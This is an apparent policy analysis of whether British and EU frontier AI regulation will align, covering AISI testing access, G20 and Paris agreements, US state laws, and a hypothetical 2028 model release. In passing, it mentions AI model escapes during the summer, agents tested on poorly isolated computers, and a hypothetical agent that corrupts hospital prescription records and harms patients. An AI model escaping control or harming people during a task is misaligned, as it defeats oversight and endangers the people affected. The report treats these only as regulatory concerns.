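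Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report cited in Constantin's article on Reynolds. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI in October as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

The institute has a lot to lose, since Narayan says no other country outside the United States has similar access. He told Sandle of Reuters in August that he would consider regulation if it became a better way to keep this access.

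Whether a law would end AISI's access depends on why developers grant it. If they mainly want expert testing, they would still have reason to grant access under a law. AISI recently found, for example, that two OpenAI models could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, which a developer should want to know about its own product. If developers cooperate mainly to persuade ministers that a law is unnecessary, passing one would remove that motive. Both reasons probably play a part, and developers have little incentive to reveal how much each one matters.

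A law could also make access for testing a condition of selling the model in Britain, rather than leaving it to the developer's goodwill. A developer can withdraw voluntary access with little consequence, but under such a law it would risk all its British revenue. But the law would guarantee only what Parliament could define in advance, such as a minimum number of days with a finished model. It could not easily make engineers share an early version, explain an odd result over the phone or mention a problem that nobody had asked about. A developer that felt under threat might send the model on the last permitted day and have lawyers answer the questions.

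AISI could not easily make up for less help. Its budget is £80 million a year, while Metreweli put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, about 25,000 times as much.

The EU's experience partly supports the case made by the officials who want to protect the voluntary arrangement. AISI received an early version of Claude Mythos for safety testing while the Commission was still asking for access, even though the EU is a far larger market. Britain's expertise and good relations seem to have mattered more than market size. But this happened before the Commission's new powers began, so it does not show how a voluntary institute compares with a regulator that can demand a model.

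The Commission's power may not cover early models. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a developer could invoke the AI Act's disputed exemption for research and testing. A British bill could avoid this uncertainty by stating when developers must start providing access. It could also let AISI keep its voluntary agreements for earlier and deeper testing, so that the statutory right would matter only when a developer refused.

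Even that would not protect AISI from an American decision. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had not published its new framework for frontier models, and that it was unclear whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, a developer could face a British law requiring access and an American rule forbidding it, and would almost certainly obey the American rule.

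## Could American law or an international agreement bring the two regimes together?

An international agreement could bring British and EU frontier AI rules closer, but only if Britain then passed a law, because none of the agreements on offer in late 2026 would bind developers. An American federal statute might help more, since British ministers could copy it with little risk of a dispute with Washington. Congress had not passed one by early December. The most likely outcome over the next year or so is a series of joint statements that change neither regime much.

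### Agreement first, law afterwards

Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on common principles before Britain legislates. At the UN General Assembly in September, he offered Britain as a broker for one worldwide set of principles and standards for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. A few hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence".

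Burnham's main opportunity is the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. Its members are 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union, so the United States, China and the EU will all take part. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the November 2027 summit, with four guardrails that the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
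- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, where the United States will hand over the group's presidency. Burnham has offered other countries AISI's expertise and set up a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. The government has not said whether the compact would be legally binding.

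Burnham told MPs that the guardrails were the start of a conversation, and noted that "guardrails" was Trump's own word. He suggested the independent experts might work inside AI laboratories. Liam Byrne asked whether developers would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to Byrne's transcript.

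The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, wants domestic and international work to happen at the same time, whereas Burnham would put the international work first. The committee has opened a call for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to bring about a global AI safety convention.

### What a G20 statement can bind

G20 leaders decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block the Manchester Compact or insist on vaguer wording. G20 declarations are also political promises that no court enforces, so even a strong text would not give AISI a right to test models or require a developer to report an incident.

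A convention would be a treaty binding the countries that ratified it, but in Britain a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. If the convention required developers to hand over models for testing, ministers would still need something like the frontier AI bill to enforce that requirement. The EU would have less to change because its law already covers much of what Burnham proposes, including incident reports.

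Britain, the EU and the United States have already signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights. The treaty leaves each signatory considerable choice over how to deal with private companies, and it did not lead to a British frontier AI law.

The G20's work on company tax is a more encouraging precedent. In October 2021 its leaders endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals. The EU then adopted a directive and Britain passed a law, and both taxes took effect on 31 December 2023. Britain and the EU ended up with very similar rules, although neither could impose them on the other.

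The United States never adopted the global minimum corporate tax, and in June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main charges. A similar exemption from AI rules would leave few frontier developers to regulate. The tax also came into force 26 months after the G20 endorsed it. At that pace, an AI agreement reached in November 2027 would lead to legal obligations in Britain in January 2030, after the next general election.

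### Who joined what in late 2026

Governments, companies and the UN produced several statements on AI safety in the autumn. The most important were:

| | Paris Call (9 November) | UN Secretary-General's call (23 November) | Dumfries House Principles (4 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks for | Common evaluation methods, shutdown mechanisms, sharing of incident reports | A global framework within a year, with independent oversight | Human accountability, caution at the frontier, a fair share of the benefits |
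| Britain | Signed | Nothing to sign yet | No government signatories announced |
| The EU itself | Not listed as a signatory | Nothing to sign yet | No government signatories announced |
| EU member states | Finland, France and the Netherlands signed | Nothing to sign yet | No government signatories announced |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

The list of countries behind the Paris Call grew after its launch. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, not including Britain, and says others may still join. The Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) mentions only that Burnham took part in the meeting. But the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

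The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Neither did China, Google or Meta. Google's absence matters to Britain because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Britain's signature is a change from February 2025, when it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which the EU signed. Burnham's government therefore seems more willing than its predecessor to take a position on AI without the United States, at least when it has little to lose.

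The Paris Call's commitments are fairly extensive on paper. Developers agree to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. That last commitment bears directly on the summer's escapes, where lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied. Governments promise whistleblowers a safe way to raise concerns. The signatories also agree to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings.

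But the text has no deadlines or shared risk limits, and developers need only support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it was too weak. The text's strongest promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The AI Act backs that promise in France, but it means little in Britain because no authority there has set compulsory safety standards for frontier models.

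An earlier statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), was more demanding. It appeared on 21 September, backed by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. It called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Paris Call cites this statement but does not repeat the demand for mandatory testing, perhaps because companies had to sign the new text too. The Commission's support in September suggests that the EU's absence from the Paris list does not mean it objects to such agreements.

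The Dumfries House Principles are even less specific. King Charles brought technology leaders together in Scotland in September, and the principles came out of their later confidential talks, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles call for people to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. They are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, so they bear on British law only by showing that developers publicly accept some responsibilities.

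UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries at an AI safety summit in Barbados to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and ways to evaluate its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Countries could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

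Guterres's deadline falls in the same month as Britain's G20 summit. The two efforts could help each other if the G20 settled the technical standards and the UN opened them to countries outside the G20. But reluctant governments could also argue in each set of talks that the decision belonged in the other.

### What American law requires

The American federal government tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, much as Britain does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, does the testing. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

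The White House briefly considered going further after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. Kevin Hassett, its chief economic adviser, suggested that developers might have to prove that models with serious security implications are safe before releasing them. But according to CSIS, the executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme for early access. The American government therefore has no general legal right to test a model before release either.

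Congress has rejected AI laws more readily than it has passed them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked for a light national framework that would override many of those laws. Some members of Congress want much stricter rules. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make developers put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before release. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends.

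The binding American rules come from the states. California's governor signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. Both apply to the developers of the most powerful models and carry much lighter duties than EU law:

| | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Risks covered | Catastrophes, plus others such as large-scale manipulation and breaches of fundamental rights | Catastrophes, such as dozens of deaths or $1 billion in damage |
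| Safety plan | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | Developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 72 hours in New York; usually 15 days in California |
| Outside evaluation | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Optional |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Required | Not in these laws |
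| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million in New York |

The thresholds differ more than they appear to, since only three of the eighteen or so models above the EU's threshold in May 2026 also exceeded the American one. The fines differ even more. For a company with turnover of €40 billion, the EU's maximum is more than a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation.

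American legislators have disagreed most about independent evaluation, which is one of Burnham's four guardrails. New York's bill originally required it, but the signed version did not. California's legislators added the requirement in July 2025 and then removed it. Illinois has since approved a law, S.B. 315, that requires it. Legislators have also lost interest in compulsory shutdown mechanisms. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that included one. Companies are evidently more willing to promise a shutdown mechanism in Paris than to accept a legal duty to build one in California. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes such a duty.

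### An American model for Britain

CSIS found four measures that recur in American and international frontier AI rules: writing a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing models for dangerous capabilities, and acting to reduce the risks. A federal statute would probably start from these measures, because the state laws already share them and the leading developers already have safety frameworks.

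Britain could put the same four duties into a short bill and also require developers to report incidents to a British authority. Ministers fear that a British law might lead developers to withhold frontier models from the country, but developers would have little reason to do so over duties they also had to meet in the United States. The American government would also find it awkward to attack a British law that resembled its own.

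Ministers could copy California's law now and save a year or more. The argument for waiting is diplomatic, since the Trump administration opposes many state AI laws and might not see a British copy of one as friendly. But if Congress overrode the state laws with something weaker, Britain would have waited for a worse model than California's law.

A British law modelled on American law would move Britain closer to the EU, because Britain starts with no legal duties on frontier AI developers. A company that met the EU's rules could reuse most of its safety documents in Britain. But the British law would not require developers to publish training summaries, assess the risk of large-scale manipulation or document models below the higher threshold.

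Such a law would also fall short of what MPs wanted in *Guardrails for growth*. The Californian and New York laws give officials neither a general right to test a model before release nor a power to halt one that fails. Britain would have to take those powers from EU law or write its own. Illinois would be a better source for a rule on independent evaluators.

### American pressure

The Trump administration has objected to European technology rules since its first weeks in office. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned the Paris AI summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. On 25 August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. On 16 December, eleven days after the EU fined X under the Digital Services Act, the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service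 companies and named several possible targets, including Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

Britain's dispute with Washington has mostly been about tax and online safety. In 2025 the two countries signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI, including joint work on AI standards. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Talks on the deal restarted in February 2026, but the two sides still disagreed over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). The United States has since threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

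American threats have changed some countries' policies. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The effect of such threats on European AI rules is much harder to find. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, but late standards were reason enough for that. It left the duties on model developers unchanged, although these affect American companies most directly. American pressure may have made the Commission slower to open cases, but this would be hard to detect from outside.

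In Britain, the stalled talks suggest that ministers have not given way on tax or online safety. The evidence that American pressure delayed the frontier AI bill is weaker, since it rests mainly on the Guardian's unnamed sources. A threat over the bill would also be less visible than one in a tax dispute, because the government could yield by not introducing it.

Britain has defence cooperation with the United States to protect as well as trade. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Burnham proposed global rules and announced a partnership with the United States on AI defence in the same UN speech. He was asking for American help against AI attacks while promoting an agreement that the American president had just rejected.

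### A common minimum, an American model or weak agreements

The most useful agreement would be a common minimum standard built on what European and American laws already share. AISI could propose ways to test for dangerous capabilities, and the G20 could endorse them. The Commission could then accept those tests as evidence of the "state-of-the-art" evaluation that the AI Act requires, without amending the Act. An existing network of government testing bodies, including those of Britain, the EU and the United States, could do much of the technical work.

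Governments seem fairly likely to agree on some test methods in 2027, because this would save everyone money without committing anyone to a law. They are much less likely to agree on common duties for developers. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. A smaller group, the "coalition of the willing" in the headline, may be more practical. Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU could require the same safety evidence from anyone who sells a frontier model to their combined population of more than 650 million. The United States would probably object, but it would not have the veto it has in the G20.

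Britain might instead follow the United States while the EU keeps its own rules. This is already the arrangement for testing, where the British and American governments both rely on voluntary agreements. Following the United States would change British policy only if Congress passed a binding law. A divided Congress has not done so, and probably won't unless there is another serious incident or developers ask for one national standard to replace the many state laws. Britain would then gain enforceable duties, but a minister who had promised to match American law would find it hard to add anything stricter.

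Agreements too weak to change either regime are more likely than either of these, at least until the end of 2027. The Paris Call is already one example. Another such agreement would do the EU little harm, because developers' duties under EU law apply regardless. It could do Britain more harm, because the government has given the need for international agreement as a reason to delay its own law. If the Manchester Compact leaves pre-release tests voluntary, ministers could present it as progress on AI safety and still say, as Jonathan Reynolds did in Constantin's report, that no country could require such tests alone.

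## Which developments would show alignment, and which lasting divergence?

The clearest sign of alignment would be a British law that let frontier developers comply by submitting the safety documents they already write for the EU. Lasting divergence would be clearest if Britain passed a law with duties that differ from the EU's and the main opposition parties also supported it. A first EU fine or another agreement to cooperate would be much weaker evidence.

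Divergence is lasting if developers' duties in Britain and the EU would still differ after a change of government or one more round of legislation. At the end of 2026 the largest difference is that Britain has no frontier AI law. This is not yet lasting divergence, because one short Act could remove most of the difference.

Britain could align with the EU by adopting its rules, by writing different rules with the same effect, or by doing nothing and relying on developers to apply their EU practices everywhere. Each of these has happened in other industries.

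### The same law

At a summit in Brussels on 20 November 2026, Britain agreed that its rules on food, plants and animal health would follow the EU's, including any later changes. Officials call this dynamic alignment. Edwicker (2026) reports in *FAQ*, a summary by the campaign group Best for Britain, that British exporters will no longer need costly health certificates and that the government expects the deal to add as much as £5.1 billion a year to the economy. In exchange, Rutter writes in *UK-EU Reset*, Britain will pay towards the cost and have only a very limited part in shaping the rules. Britain also secured some exceptions and transition periods.

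Under dynamic alignment on frontier AI, British law would change whenever the EU amended its duties for model developers or moved the computing threshold. Britain would gain less from this than from aligning on food, which removes border inspections, because models reach customers over the internet and face no border checks. A British developer that sells in the EU must comply with the AI Act whatever British law requires.

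Britain has aligned more loosely with the EU on product safety. After Brexit, it planned to replace the EU's CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, with a British one. Manufacturers complained about having to certify the same goods twice. The government repeatedly postponed the change, and in 2024 it extended recognition of the CE mark indefinitely for many products. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers treat a product that meets specified EU requirements as meeting the British ones.

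That Act covers tangible products, so ministers probably couldn't use it for a model that customers rent online. But a frontier AI bill could similarly make compliance with the EU's AI Act one way of complying with British law. Britain would not have to negotiate this with the EU or pay for it, and could end the arrangement at any time.

### Different laws with the same effect

Britain kept the EU's data protection law when it left. In June 2021 the European Commission decided that British protection was "adequate", which allows companies to send personal data from the EU to Britain without extra safeguards. The protection must be essentially equivalent, but the wording of the law can differ. Britain loosened parts of its law in 2025, including the limits on automated decisions, and that December the Commission still renewed its decision until the end of 2031.

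The two laws have diverged but still have similar effects. But the Commission alone decides what is adequate, and the EU's Court of Justice can overrule it, as it did with data transfers to the United States in 2015 and 2020.

The AI Act has no adequacy procedure for GPAI models, so the EU could not formally exempt developers from any of its duties for complying with a British law, even one that gave the same protection. Readers will have to compare the two laws duty by duty to know whether they have the same effect.

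CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks, including six American state bills and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. It found four shared measures that an American federal law might start from, but much less agreement on which models and harms to cover. A British law could therefore include the same four measures as the EU's rules and still leave out half the models they cover, or all the risks to fundamental rights. Scope is probably a better test than the list of duties of whether British and EU rules would have similar effects.

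### One set of practices everywhere

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' habit of following EU rules worldwide because separate versions of a product would cost more. For example, the EU required a common charging port on new phones from the end of 2024, and Apple switched its new iPhones to that port everywhere in 2023. But when another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU, Apple at first allowed them only there. Varying a phone's software by country is much cheaper than making phones with different ports.

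Some aspects of frontier AI favour alignment, while others leave room for divergence. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so a test of whether that model can help make a weapon is as informative in Britain as in France. Better protection against theft of the model's weights also helps everyone. Developers can more easily vary filters, features and release dates from country to country.

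The evidence for a Brussels effect in AI is suggestive. Most of the leading American developers have signed the Code of Practice, but companies were already moving in this direction, so the EU may partly have codified existing practice. CSIS notes that 20 companies signed safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the Code appeared, and describes governments' rules and companies' practices as developing together.

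Better evidence of EU influence would come from a practice that developers had resisted. For example, industry objected to the Code's rule on independent evaluators. If companies began to use such evaluators for every frontier model, including those not yet released in Europe, and cited the Code as the reason, EU influence would be hard to dispute. The effect would be weak if they used them only where the Code allowed no exception.

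Open-weight models are harder for the EU to influence. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, notes that Italy banned the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek within 72 hours in early 2025, but people could still download the model's weights. In one of the commentary's three scenarios, the size of the EU market helps persuade open-weight developers to adopt safer release practices. The commentary recommends putting duties on platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. If the EU did this and the platforms removed dangerous models worldwide, Britain would benefit without passing a law.

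Britain is unlikely to influence developers elsewhere as much as the EU does. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, write that it lacks "the EU's market-shaping power". They recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI that works from broad principles. Such a regulator could provide protection similar to the AI Act's without copying the Act.

If Britain relied on companies' EU practices, developers would behave the same way in both places, but only the EU would require them to. This is a weakness for Britain, because a developer could drop the practices in Britain at any time.

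### Do the talks between Britain and the EU cover AI?

The talks cover cooperation on AI, but not common rules for its developers. Edwicker reports that at the November summit the two sides promised to promote safe and responsible AI before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, and that they intend to launch a Digital Partnership early in 2027. Shepherd (2026) writes in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* that the partnership could include AI safety, quantum computing and digital wallets, though the leaders had not settled how it would work.

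Shepherd also quotes the two sides' intention to cooperate on technology "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". This wording suits both, since Britain has not promised to follow the AI Act and the EU has not promised Britain any say in it.

AI is also missing from the plans for dynamic alignment. The House of Lords European Affairs Committee's *Dynamic alignment* (2026) lists three prospective agreements that would require it, on food, emissions trading and electricity. The government has since introduced the *European Partnership Bill* to implement the first two. The bill has a clause on designating further treaties, which might make it easier to implement an AI treaty later, but neither the UK nor the EU has announced plans for one.

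A treaty on AI rules seems unlikely before the next British election. Rutter reports that Andy Burnham said he had no new items to add to the negotiations in this parliament and would instead consider what to put in Labour's next manifesto. Negotiations have also been slow. The food and emissions deals took 18 months from the first summit to the second, and the two sides still disagree about whether the deals depend on lower university fees for EU students.

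The Digital Partnership could still help AISI and the AI Office share information about frontier AI. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. AISI could use what the AI Office learns from its compulsory requests, and the AI Office could use AISI's expertise in testing. But AISI is not a regulator, so the Commission's lawyers might doubt that it qualifies. A British law that gave AISI a formal role or created a regulator could solve this problem.

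Britain has made a similar offer to the United States. Kirkwood notes that the 2025 technology deal between the two countries includes aligning their AI policies. Aligning with the United States need not pull Britain away from the EU if all three accept the same tests for dangerous capabilities, but it would if Britain promised Washington not to impose duties that EU law already imposes.

### What to look for

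Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, the month the Commission is due to finish its full review of the AI Act. The developments most worth watching until then are listed below, with what each would mean.

| Development | Alignment if | Lasting divergence if | Settles nothing if |
|---|---|---|---|
| First EU fine on a frontier developer | The company fixes the fault worldwide and Britain adopts the same standard | The company fixes it only in the EU, and a British Act with cross-party support permits the practice | The fine is for late or misleading answers |
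| British statute | It requires testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for roughly the same models | Its duties conflict with the EU's or are much narrower, and the main opposition parties support it | It only gives AISI a legal basis |
| British acceptance of Code of Practice documents | The law says they satisfy British duties | The law makes the regulator demand different evidence for the same risks | AISI reads them by agreement |
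| Weakening of the EU's GPAI chapter | The EU drops duties that Britain has also decided against | The EU drops duties that a widely supported British Act imposes | The EU only moves a deadline or exempts old models |
| Separate safety documents for each market | They describe the same tests and safeguards | They describe different safeguards because the laws require them | Only the format, language or redactions differ |
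| UK–EU Digital Partnership | Each side agrees to use the other's test results | A binding agreement with another country prevents Britain from doing so | It promises cooperation on AI safety |
| Change of British government | The new government keeps a law close to the EU's | The new government keeps a law that differs from the EU's | The new government announces a review |

An EU fine cannot change British law, so the company's response matters more than the amount. If the Commission fined a company for testing dangerous agents on poorly isolated computers, the company would probably improve the isolation for all its tests, which would make Britain safer too. If the fault were instead in a chatbot's filter, the company could fix it for EU customers and leave the British version unchanged.

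A weaker GPAI chapter would be the hardest of these developments to interpret. If the EU repealed its safety duties while Britain still had no law, the two regimes would become almost identical, but only because neither would legally require safety measures, so alignment is a poor measure of safety. A narrower change, such as repealing the duty to publish a summary of training data, could bring the EU closer to a future British law without weakening the tests for dangerous capabilities.

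Separate documents would be weak evidence of divergence by themselves, because companies already write them for legal reasons. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework for complying with California's new law, in addition to the safety policy it already applied to the whole company. Documents that describe different treatment of the same model would be stronger evidence.

### Signs that are easy to misread

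The delay to the EU's high-risk rules has temporarily brought the EU closer to Britain on uses of AI. For example, older laws are now the main rules for recruitment software sold in both Britain and France. But the delay never covered frontier developers' safety duties, and the EU moved further from Britain on those when it began enforcing them in August 2026.

The British government's clause on AI agents in the Cyber bill is another doubtful sign of alignment. The article in which Smith criticises the clause presents Britain as following the EU, and both do seek powers over foreign technology companies. But the clause mainly affects organisations that use agents. Even strict regulations under it would not require every frontier developer to assess its models before release.

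Britain's rules are much weaker than the EU's, but a British frontier AI law could make them stricter than the EU's instead of aligning the two. It could require a regulator's approval before release, which EU law does not, or apply to experimental models that the AI Act may exempt.

Differences between British and EU law matter less when a developer can obey both by following the stricter one. If Britain required an incident report within 72 hours and the EU's Code allowed 15 days, the company could send both reports within 72 hours with little extra burden. A British secrecy rule that stopped the company from giving the Commission test results required by EU law would be more serious, because the company could not comply with both laws, however cautious it was.

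Finally, regulators can disagree about a model even if their laws match. If Britain stopped the release of a model that the Commission allowed, it would be worth checking whether the regulators had applied different standards or only judged the same evidence differently. One such case would not establish lasting divergence, but several with the same pattern might.

### A model released in June 2028

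Suppose an American company that has signed the Code of Practice wants to release a model in Britain and the EU on 15 June 2028. Training took 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the EU's current threshold. Only the company holds the weights, and the EU has not changed its rules for frontier developers.

Whatever Britain does, the company must meet the EU's duties for models with systemic risk. Under the Code, it must also give the AI Office two main safety documents: a framework explaining how it manages systemic risks in general, and a report on this particular model.

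Suppose Britain has no frontier AI act, or has one of two possible acts. Both acts give AISI 30 days with the finished model before release, require incident reports within 72 hours and let a regulator stop a dangerous release. They differ only in the safety documents they accept. One requires a full report in a format designed by the British regulator, while the other accepts the EU documents with a short supplement on anything specific to Britain.

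| | No British act | Act with its own regulator and report | Act that accepts EU documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety documents for Britain | None required | A full British report | The EU documents and a supplement |
| AISI's access before release | Only if the company agrees | From 16 May at the latest | From 16 May at the latest |
| If AISI finds a serious danger | AISI can only advise | The regulator can stop the release | The regulator can stop the release |
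| Serious incident in Britain on 1 July | No frontier AI duty to report it | Report by 4 July | Report by 4 July |
| Main extra work for the company | None | A second report, and perhaps different tests | The supplement |

Without an act, the difference would be noticeable in Britain mainly if something went wrong. If AISI found a serious danger in early June and the company disagreed, the company could still release the model in Britain.

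An act that required a separate British report would give Britain more control over what the company had to show. The regulator could ask about dangers that the EU documents covered too briefly, such as an attack on a computer system that only British hospitals use. But if most of the report repeated what the company had told the Commission, it would duplicate work, as the abandoned plan to replace the CE mark would have done.

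The act that accepts EU documents would avoid most of that repetition. It should probably accept any documents written to comply with the AI Act, because developers that had not signed the Code would have no Code documents to send. Developers would have to send the documents to Britain themselves unless the Commission had permission to share them.

The EU documents could not replace incident reports. Suppose that on 1 July an agent built on the model corrupts prescription records at a British hospital and seriously harms several patients. The company might not have to tell the AI Office, because the EU's rules mainly concern risks in the EU. Even if it did have to, the Code would give it until 16 July to report. Britain would need its own reporting duty to be sure of hearing about the incident, and to hear sooner.

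Accepting EU documents would also leave Britain exposed to changes in EU requirements. If the Code later required less testing, the documents would contain less evidence. Ministers could list the tests that the documents must include and ask the company for anything the EU no longer required. Parliament would then keep control of the standard without making developers write everything twice.

Either act would need to pass unusually quickly to apply to this model. Even a bill introduced in June 2027 would be too late if it moved at the Online Safety Act's pace. A law that accepted EU documents could probably take effect sooner, because the regulator would not have to design a complete reporting system first.

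A British act that required the same documents as the EU might also last longer than one that required a separate report. A new government that repealed it would save developers little work, since they would still have to write those documents for the EU. Developers would have more reason to lobby against a separate report, though they might oppose the power to stop a release under either act.
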